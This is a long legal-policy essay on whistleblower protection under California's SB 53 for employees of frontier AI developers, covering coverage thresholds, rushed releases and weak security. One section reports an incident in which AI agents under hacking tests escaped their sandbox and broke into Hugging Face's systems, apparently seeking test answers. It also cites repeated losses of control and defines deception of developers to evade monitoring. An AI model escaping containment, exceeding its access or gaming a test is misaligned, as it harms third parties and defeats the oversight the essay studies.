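A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework and follow it.

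Estimates of which companies SB 53 covers have varied widely. When the bill was signed, McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* named OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as covered companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that, as of 26 January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and that only OpenAI was large.

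That count is almost certainly too low now. The revenue test includes affiliates, so SpaceX's revenue counts toward the total for xAI, which it owns. Anthropic, Google and Meta earn far more than $500 million a year, and their leading models have very probably passed the computing threshold, though developers rarely publish the figures. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for the Act, which suggests it considers itself covered.

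Section 1102.5 should still protect an employee who reports a violation after reasonably but wrongly assuming that her employer meets the size tests. Reporting a danger is riskier for her, because § 1107.1 binds only companies that actually are frontier developers.

### Reports of danger where no law is broken

Under § 1107.1, a covered employee may report the developer's activities if she has reasonable cause to believe they create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. She may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

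*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the Act for leaving it unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority" and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The question about Congress is a real problem, but the other hardly matters, since the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. More strangely, § 1107.1 doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their incident reports there, so a covered employee who reports a danger to that office may have no protection.

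A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
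- evade the control of its developer or user

The Act excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form without an AI model, from the federal government's lawful activity, and from harm involving other software if the model didn't materially contribute. A fall in share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

If the employee in the Institute for Law & AI's biological weapons example is a covered employee in California, she can now report the danger without identifying a law that the release broke. But the definition probably doesn't cover a cyberattack that criminals direct a model to carry out, however much damage it does, because a human is supervising the attack.

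The single-incident rule excludes serious harms that are spread across several incidents. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives, but in different ways and at different times. A covered employee who foresaw all of those deaths might still be unable to report them as a catastrophic risk.

### Who is a covered employee?

A covered employee is one who is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

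- Someone gets unauthorised access to model weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

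A covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, and any employee can report that the company has broken its framework even if no one is ever hurt. The San Francisco Public Press, in an investigation of how the bill changed, reported that employees are generally protected only after a safety problem has caused injury or death, unless they predict a catastrophe. This seems to misread the list, which helps determine what companies must report and whose jobs make them covered employees but doesn't limit what those employees may report.

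It is much less clear which jobs count. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover a large share of a developer's staff, including anyone responsible for information security. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that handles catastrophic risks.

The Act directs courts to construe it liberally, which favours the broad reading. But an earlier version of the bill protected every employee who reported a catastrophic risk, and a judge will assume that the Legislature intended its change to have an effect, which favours the narrow reading. The most natural reading probably covers people who evaluate dangerous capabilities, build monitoring systems, respond to incidents or guard the model weights, along with the managers who decide what to do about the results. It probably doesn't cover a salesperson or an engineer who designs the chat window.

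Both sections protect only employees, so contractors may not be protected. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a good lawyer could argue that the Act covers certain contractors. The best argument relies on another part of California's Labor Code, which presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company shows, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. A developer might struggle to show that about someone who has tested its models full-time for a year, though the rule has many exceptions.

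The presumption doesn't help people who work for an outside evaluation firm, since they are already employees of that firm. If the firm fires an evaluator for telling the state that a developer broke the law, she could probably still sue the firm, because California's appeals courts have applied § 1102.5 to reports of lawbreaking by people other than the employer. But nothing in SB 53 stops the developer from dropping the firm. Ganz and Koch add that a confidentiality agreement can keep evaluators from reporting a catastrophic risk to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board.

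### How the bill became narrower

Legislators added most of these limits late in the bill's passage. In July 2025 the bill protected any employee who reported a catastrophic risk. It also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that helped them assess or manage such risks. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September, and the main rewrite was on 5 September, according to the California Legislature's final analysis. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

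| | Bill in July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger | Any employee, with some protection for outside evaluators | Covered employees |
| What they may report | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Events that count | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
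| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control that the company must report | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | If it causes death or injury |

The casualty threshold went down, which helps whistleblowers, but nearly everything else moved in the developers' favour.

It isn't clear who asked for the changes. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

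An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the threshold will still discourage people from reporting. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, overstated the problem when she said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Still, few engineers can say whether a failure would hurt 30 people or 300, and those who aren't sure may keep quiet. Luskin argues that such a high threshold has no precedent in whistleblower law. The San Francisco Public Press compared the Act with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

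Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, argued for narrow coverage. He said that if the bill protected too many people, more of them would use the protections unfairly against the companies, which worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into public disputes.

The concern about trade secrets seems weak here. Section 1107.1 protects reports only to the government or inside the company, so it doesn't protect an employee, covered or not, who gives a secret to a newspaper. The Act also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. A better argument, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the law's advantages, is that people who work on severe risks will send better-informed reports. Poor reports could easily overwhelm a state office with few AI specialists.

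But people who don't work on severe risks sometimes notice them. An infrastructure engineer may be the first to see that an agent is using a machine it shouldn't be able to reach. The requirement of reasonable cause already removes protection from careless reports, so there seems to be little reason to exclude her.

### The risk memo and three variations

Under California law, the risk memo, with its two skipped tests and gaps in monitoring, is a strong violation report because a large frontier developer must comply with its framework and this one didn't. The engineer can send the memo to her manager or to the Attorney General, whatever her job is, and she doesn't have to show that anyone could have died. Even if another team had quietly run the missing tests, the reasonable belief standard should still protect her. It would help her to quote the sentence that promised the five tests.

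Her complaint about monitoring describes another violation if the company promised in its framework to monitor all internal use. If it promised only "appropriate" monitoring, the company can argue that it kept its promise.

**If the framework never promised the tests**, skipping them is not a violation, and a promise in another document may not be enough to make it one. Anthropic, for example, published its compliance framework for the Act separately from its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so an employee there would need to check which one contains the promise. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI rewrote its framework after a security incident in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Employees have fewer violations to report when a developer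 promises less, much as a developer is harder to accuse of fraud when it has warned its shareholders frankly.

The engineer could still report a false statement, such as an announcement by the company that it had tested the model thoroughly. Otherwise she has to be a covered employee and report a danger, and a missing test alone is poor evidence of a specific danger. Her report would be much stronger if she could write that the previous model nearly crossed the company's threshold for helping with biological weapons, that the new model is more capable, and that nobody has tested the safeguard meant to prevent such help.

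**The expected harm is 49 deaths.** If the framework promised the tests, the number of deaths doesn't matter, because violation reports have no casualty threshold. For a danger report, the Institute for Law & AI reads the Act as treating a risk of 49 deaths as too small to qualify. That is right if nobody else would be seriously injured. But the Act counts deaths and serious injuries together, and an accident that kills 49 people will usually seriously injure at least two more.

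"Expected" can also mean an average, but the Act sets a minimum for the size of the possible incident, not for the average toll. A 5% chance of an incident that kills 980 people therefore meets the threshold, although its expected toll is 49. The risk must still be "foreseeable and material", but the Act doesn't define how likely an incident must be to qualify.

**If the engineer works outside the safety team**, she is still protected if she reports that the company broke its framework. She loses protection for a report of danger unless a court accepts that her work includes managing the relevant risks. She has a good argument for this if she maintains the monitoring software, but almost certainly doesn't if she only heard about the missing tests in conversation, even if what she heard was true.

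### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. AI agents running on the models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were apparently looking for the test's answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. About 700 agents took part in the attack, Mission Local reported.

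Hugging Face described the breach publicly on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation on 26 August, and *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers what it still left out. The most important finding for whistleblowers is that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

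#### An employee who warned beforehand

Suppose an OpenAI engineer told her manager in June that agents could get out of the test environment and that nobody was watching them closely enough. Whether she made a violation report depends first on what OpenAI had published. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. If OpenAI made those assurances in its published framework and didn't keep them, or if they were misleading statements about catastrophic risk, any employee could report the violation, but breaking a purely internal policy doesn't violate SB 53.

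But § 1102.5 covers violations of any state statute, and the complaint's caption cites two others. One is California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which can include activities that endanger a whole community. If a court accepts that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards breaks these laws, many reports of danger will also count as reports of violations. Any employee could make them, and the 50-casualty threshold would not apply. Such a ruling would probably matter more than how "covered employee" is eventually interpreted.

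No court has ruled on this theory. An employee who gives the same warning today can cite the Attorney General's complaint as evidence that her belief is reasonable, while an employee who gave it in June would have had to come up with the theory on her own.

Her warning might also count as a danger report if she was a covered employee. That depends on what she had reasonable cause to believe in June, even though the incident killed nobody and there is no sign that it did $1 billion in damage. A single cyberattack can do that much damage. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion. If she knew that agents had already escaped and that the models could find new security flaws on their own, she had a fair case. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during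 testing. The count doesn't show how serious each occasion was, but an engineer who had seen many of them would have better grounds for her warning than one who was speculating.

#### An employee who reported late disclosure

Suppose a colleague complained in late July that OpenAI had failed to report the incident to the state on time. She would probably be wrong about the law. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, which also counted financial damage from a loss of control, OpenAI might well have had to report it.

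KQED gives a further reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but this overstates the exclusion. It covers only models that deceive their developer during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion might not have applied if its agents deceived the company to escape its monitoring, and did so in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

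So the colleague's mistake could have been reasonable, at least before Snow spoke. After that, it would be harder to defend as reasonable, though a state official's view doesn't bind a court and she might know facts that he didn't. The timing would also count against her, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and it went public five days after Hugging Face's post, well within 15 days. She would need some evidence that managers had known for longer.

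If she objected only that the public deserved to hear sooner, neither section would protect her, because the 15-day rule requires companies to inform the state, not the public.

### What the Attorney General can do with a report

Ganz and Koch point out that SB 53 requires companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred, which leaves employees to report specific dangers before then. (Companies must, however, report deception by a model even if nobody has been hurt.) Much therefore depends on what the Attorney General does with employees' reports.

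Covered employees can write to the Attorney General's office or use its whistleblower hotline. The office may pass their reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, it must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties that SB 53 imposes on large frontier developers. The Act doesn't oblige the office to investigate any particular report.

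The Institute for Law & AI worries that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has broken a law. A covered employee could then make a well-founded report and keep her job, but nobody would act on the report.

The OpenAI case makes this look somewhat less likely. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and announced it the next day (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena seeks more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that Bonta sued on 16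 November. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident he sued over, which shows that older laws give his office some power over dangerous conduct, though the court has yet to decide whether they give it enough.

The lawsuit also shows why the state needs insiders. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, some OpenAI employees could give the state's lawyers information that the subpoenas didn't produce. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who did so, provided she had reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed a violation. That shouldn't be hard to show, since the state is already alleging violations in court.

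The office also has to understand what employees send it. In 2025, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by AIWI, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered, and the survey predates the investigation of OpenAI, so employees may feel differently now.

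Employees who have warned only their managers may still come to a government's attention. The Next Web reported that Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of staff who raised safety concerns. SB 53 keeps covered employees' reports out of California's public records, but this doesn't limit what another state can demand from the company.

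## When is a complaint about a release rushed by competition protected?

An AI developer in the United States may lawfully bring a release forward because a rival has just launched a better model, and antitrust law is partly meant to keep companies competing in this way. An engineer who reports only that her employer hurried has therefore reported something legal, which makes this the hardest kind of safety complaint to protect. For protection, she has to connect the hurry to a broken commitment, a false statement, a breached safety duty or a danger that the law recognises.

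The release memo makes none of these connections. It says only that tests cut short to keep up with a rival are less reliable.

She has a point, because cutting a test short tends to make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities by trying to get the best performance they can out of a model, with better prompts, better tools and repeated attempts. A model that fails a task on the second day may manage it on the tenth, once the testers have learned how to prompt it. Anthropic gave some support for this in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and said the extra time had produced better evaluations. It also lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

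### A broken commitment

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own safety framework, so the engineer should first check what the framework requires about testing time. If the developer committed only to running five tests, running each for four days instead of ten still complies. The shortened tests may violate the framework if it sets a minimum length or number of attempts.

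An employee should also read what the company's framework promises about the decision to release. Under the California Legislature's text, a framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model, and how it uses outside testers. If the framework says that a safety committee will review the final results, and the committee met before they were ready, that is a violation however long the tests ran. Companies on a compressed schedule probably break promises of this kind more often than they skip a test altogether.

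A warning is most useful before the release, when the company may not have violated anything yet. But SB 53's own whistleblower section protects a covered employee who reports that the developer "has violated" the Act, and § 1102.5 protects one who reports information that discloses a violation. An engineer who writes "if we launch on Tuesday, we will break our framework" is predicting a violation. She can argue that managers already failed to implement the framework when they approved the schedule, but a court might disagree. Section 1102.5 separately protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law, so refusing to sign off on the release could be safer than writing a memo about it.

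### A false statement

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. Suppose the company writes that its testers could not get the model to give useful help with a biological weapon, but leaves out that they stopped after four of ten planned days. The sentence is true, but many readers would assume that the testers had finished, and SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

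SB 53 allows the company to argue in its defence that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time. That defence is much weaker if the engineer had told the people drafting the summary that the tests were too short. Her early memo may have had little protection when she sent it, but it could mean that the company left the problem out knowingly rather than carelessly. She could then report the published summary as a violation.

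The release memo doesn't mention anything the company published. Comparing the test logs with the published summary would strengthen her legal position more than any detail about the rival. It would also help her if the company had misled customers or investors.

### A breached safety duty

No California statute sets how long AI developers must test their models. SB 53 comes closest in its opening findings, where the Legislature wrote that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But those words express the Legislature's intent and impose no duty, so a company can't violate them.

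California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, so it would be a stretch to say that a hurried release violates that rule before anyone has been hurt. The engineer has a better argument based on the Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI. If the court accepts that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is an unfair business practice or a public nuisance, releasing one after inadequate tests could be too. The engineer would still have to explain why this model is dangerous, and the memo says only that the company knows less about it than it should.

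### A recognised danger

Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk without identifying a violation. Unreliable test results are poor evidence of such a danger, but partial results might be much better evidence. Suppose a model's success rate on a weapons-related task rose from 5% to 30% over four days, and managers stopped the test on the fifth. An engineer could name the task, describe the trend and explain what the missing days might have revealed.

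A model is equally risky whether its developer released it out of rivalry or carelessness, but evidence of rivalry can help rebut the company's explanation. If managers say they stopped testing because the results had levelled off, messages about beating a competitor's launch date make that harder to believe.

### When the company changes the promise first

Suppose the framework promises ten days for each test, but managers allow only four and the company releases the model. Any employee can report that violation. But if the company changes "ten days" to "adequate time" the day before the release, there is probably no violation to report, even though the model and the tests are the same.

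SB 53 does little to prevent this. A developer can make a material change to its framework without anyone's approval, and it has 30 days to publish the change and justify it. The Act doesn't define an acceptable justification, so a developer could apparently say that its rivals test for four days. The 30 days seem to run from the change, so a company could release a model under terms the public hasn't seen. An engineer who relied on the version on the website would then be wrong about the violation, but her belief would be reasonable until she learned of the change. Changing the framework after the release doesn't undo an earlier violation.

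If the company says it shortened the tests because its methods had improved, but an employee knows that managers did it to catch up with a rival, she can also report a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. She would have no such statement to report if the company openly gave competition as the reason.

#### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic blamed competition when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep its models' risks at acceptable levels. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened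 competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund describe another of the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

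*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. But they point out that the existing safeguards stayed in place, and that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept.

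That seems right as a judgment about candour, but a potential whistleblower is left with fewer broken promises to report.

The February change had less legal effect than the headlines suggested, because Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is a separate document and the change did not by itself remove any duty under the Act. But a developer could loosen a compliance framework in much the same way. When Anthropic announced its framework in December 2025, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensifies. The Act requires a company to make such a change public, but doesn't stop the company from making it.

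The new policy also makes some promises depend on rivals. Anthropic says it will delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It makes a similar promise for cases where all its leading competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and its own safeguards are weaker. An employee who suspects a breach would need to know how far along the other companies are, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about them itself.

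Promises about procedure are easier to check. The policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, to approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. An employee can probably find out whether they approved it. But the policy is voluntary, so skipping this approval would violate SB 53 only if the compliance framework contained the same promise or the company misled people about it.

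### What happened at OpenAI

Employees have complained about hurried releases for years. In August 2024, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter citing several of these complaints. One former employee had described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. The letter separately cited an employee's warnings that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o through a compressed safety timeline before its release that May. OpenAI told the Washington Post that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

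The letter also described a 2022 test in India in which Microsoft used the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this and later admitted it. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) calls the test a direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures.

SB 53 would treat these complaints differently if they arose today and the model were large enough for the Act to apply. An employee who reported the missing approval would have a good case if the company had promised that step in its published framework. The company might answer that it had shared the model mainly for evaluation, which the Act doesn't count as deployment. The GPT-4o complaint looks much more like the release memo, because OpenAI tested the model and the dispute was about whether it had tested it well enough in the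 time available.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. According to TechSpot, she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, which Altman had announced the previous October. OpenAI says that it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. Sayidali and colleagues note that she was dismissed within weeks of raising child-safety concerns, and argue that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation.

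The public evidence doesn't show whose account is true. But even if OpenAI's is false, Beiermeister might have no claim under whistleblower law. Adults may lawfully read sexual content, and sexual content is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Her claim would be stronger if she had warned that the plan would break a law protecting children. Since 1 January 2026, for example, California's law on companion chatbots has required operators to take reasonable measures against showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors. It isn't publicly known whether she gave such a warning, or whether the law would apply to the planned product.

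### Industries that regulate the pressure itself

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new planes on its behalf. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to match a new Airbus model, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. House investigators reported that in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing staff who did certification work said they had perceived undue pressure.

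Congress responded in 2020 with 49 U.S.C. § 44742, which makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large passenger planes to interfere with these employees. In FindLaw's text, interference means either giving the employee additional duties that conflict with certification or "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would see as intended to influence the employee's work improperly. The supervisor can face a personal fine. Employees must promptly report interference to a designated office at the company, which must investigate and tell the FAA what it found. The section was still in force in August 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*.

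A certification engineer therefore only has to show that her supervisor threatened her over a test result, not that the plane is unsafe or that anyone falsified a test. But an AI version of this law might not cover the release memo, because moving a launch date is neither a threat nor harassment. The AI engineer would have a stronger claim under the rule on conflicting duties if managers had also reassigned her testers to fix bugs for the launch.

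The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011), known as 10 CFR 50.7, bars nuclear companies and their contractors from punishing employees who tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or their employer about possible violations. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice after telling the employer why it is unlawful. The NRC has long interpreted these protections broadly. In a 1986 letter to Duke Power, which it summarises in *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations*, it said that employees are protected even if they report safety problems or faults in quality assurance only to their employer.

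The text of the nuclear whistleblower law mostly protects reports of violations, but nuclear companies have so many detailed duties that a rushed inspection will often breach one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quality assurance rules have long required that the staff who check safety work be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule. An inspector who reports that managers overruled her to meet a start-up date is therefore reporting a possible violation, whereas an AI evaluator with a similar complaint has no such rule to cite.

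The NRC can suspend or revoke a company's licence for retaliation. It can also act against the individual responsible, as its *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* explains. These details could change, because the agency is rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order. However, none of the rules listed in the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* has employee protection in its title.

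### What an equivalent AI rule would have to specify

Copying either model would be difficult because nobody has to certify or license a frontier model before its release. Aviation law protects people who do a defined job for the FAA. An AI rule would first have to define the job, perhaps as the risk assessment that SB 53 already requires companies to describe in their frameworks. It would then have to settle several other points:

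- **Who is protected.** Outside testers would need protection as well as employees, since a developer can put pressure on them by threatening not to hire them again.
- **What counts as improper pressure.** Threats and conflicting duties are easy to carry over from aviation. A ban on tight deadlines would be unworkable. A narrower rule could forbid managers to shorten a planned test until the lead evaluator has recorded whether the shorter version still supports the conclusion.
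- **Which framework applies.** The rule could hold the company to the version in force when testing of the model began, so that it couldn't loosen a promise halfway through.
- **Who receives the report and how quickly.** An office that reads it three months after the release can't do much about the release.
- **What the company and its managers stand to lose.** SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer takes in more than $28 million every three weeks, since the Act's definition requires annual revenue above $500 million.

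Under such a rule, evaluators could ask for more time than they need, and companies might plan shorter tests from the start in response. The recording requirement seems like the best compromise because managers would still decide when to release the model, but they couldn't later say that nobody had told them the test was too short. It would also have given the engineer in the release memo a specific breach to report if her managers had ignored it.

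### Complaining together

Employees who can't rely on a whistleblower law may have some protection if they complain as a group. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". An employee who complains alone can also be protected if she speaks for her colleagues or is trying to persuade them to act with her. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, changed its approach to complaints by one person in 2019 and again in 2023, so a letter signed by several employees is safer.

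The complaint must also concern the employees' own interests as workers, and a memo about public safety often doesn't. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home. The Board refused to protect them because they were worried about the patients rather than their own working conditions. In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), it protected school-bus drivers whose letters raised concerns about their pay and conditions, but not those who had written only about safety or the bus company's record.

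Five evaluators who jointly write that shortened tests endanger the public would probably be in the nurses' position. They would have a much better claim if they objected that the new launch date meant 80-hour weeks and cancelled leave. They would also have a decent argument if managers pressed them to sign conclusions they didn't believe, since they could face discipline for refusing or blame if the conclusions proved wrong. They shouldn't normally lose protection for also raising the public danger in a genuine complaint about working conditions.

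The Act excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors. It almost certainly wouldn't cover a vice president such as Beiermeister, and it might not cover the head of a small evaluation team who can hire or discipline its members. Senior safety staff are therefore among the least likely to be protected, although they are often the first to hear that a launch date has moved.

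## When is a report of weak cybersecurity protected?

Companies tend to promise more about their security than about how long they will test a model. They describe their controls to customers and investors, and many of their contracts list specific safeguards. An employee who reports weak security is therefore more likely to have found a broken promise than one who reports a rushed release. But she may have no protection if nobody has stolen anything, since few laws require a company to guard its own property well.

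### Stolen weights, exposed data and missing controls

An engineer might complain that someone could steal the model weights, that customers' data is exposed, or that the company never set up controls it had promised. A single access log that nobody reads could lead to all three complaints, but different laws cover them.

Exposed customer data is the easiest security weakness to report. California requires businesses to take reasonable measures to protect certain personal information about residents. The FTC also treats very poor data security as an unfair business practice, and the federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) that it can. An engineer in California who finds customers' passwords on an open server can therefore name a law that her company is probably breaking. Section 1102.5 protects her if she tells a manager or a government agency, even if no hacker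 has found the passwords.

No comparable law covers model weights. They aren't personal information, and no general federal rule specifies how a developer must guard them. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced weights, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. A developer usually commits no crime by making its weights easy to steal, although the theft itself is a crime.

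If a developer lacks security controls it promised, the law that applies depends on who received the promise. SB 53 covers promises in the safety framework, while false promises to investors or customers may be fraud. If the customer is a federal agency, other statutes also apply, and some provide for payments to whistleblowers.

### What SB 53 covers before a theft

Under SB 53, copying a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes harm. The Labor Code's definition counts death, injury and property loss, but the definition that determines what companies must report to the Office of Emergency Services counts only death and bodily injury. Even if a spy copied the weights of the world's best model, the developer might have nothing to report until somebody was hurt.

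Even under the Labor Code's version, the theft of a model's weights may not count as property loss. Copying the weights leaves the developer's own copy intact, so an employee would have to argue that the company lost the secrecy that made the weights valuable. A fall in the share price probably wouldn't help her argument, because according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a loss of equity value doesn't count as property loss.

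The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect employees merely for warning of the risk of a critical safety incident, even if they give the warning inside the company. To be protected, a warning about weak security has to qualify as a report of a broken duty or of a catastrophic danger.

An employee who reports weak security usually has a better argument if they point to a duty the company has broken. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a safety framework to cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from insiders as well as outsiders. If a company promises in its framework to review its access logs and never starts, it has not implemented the framework, and any employee can report that failure.

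But the company chooses what to promise. For example, the main security standard in a 2025 version of Anthropic's voluntary policy did not cover threats from insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. If a developer put the same exclusion in its SB 53 framework, a report that 400 such insiders could take the weights might not describe a breach of the framework.

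A covered employee can also argue that weak security creates a catastrophic risk. The Act's definition of that term includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, which suits this kind of complaint. The employee has to describe how a theft could lead to harm on the scale the Act requires, and her best evidence may be the company's own risk report. Suppose that, according to that report, the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but filters prevent this. A thief with the weights can run the model without the filters, so the company's case that the model is safe depends on nobody stealing it. If the model lacks dangerous abilities, the theft might cost the developer a lot of money without creating a catastrophic risk.

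### The definition of an "AI security vulnerability"

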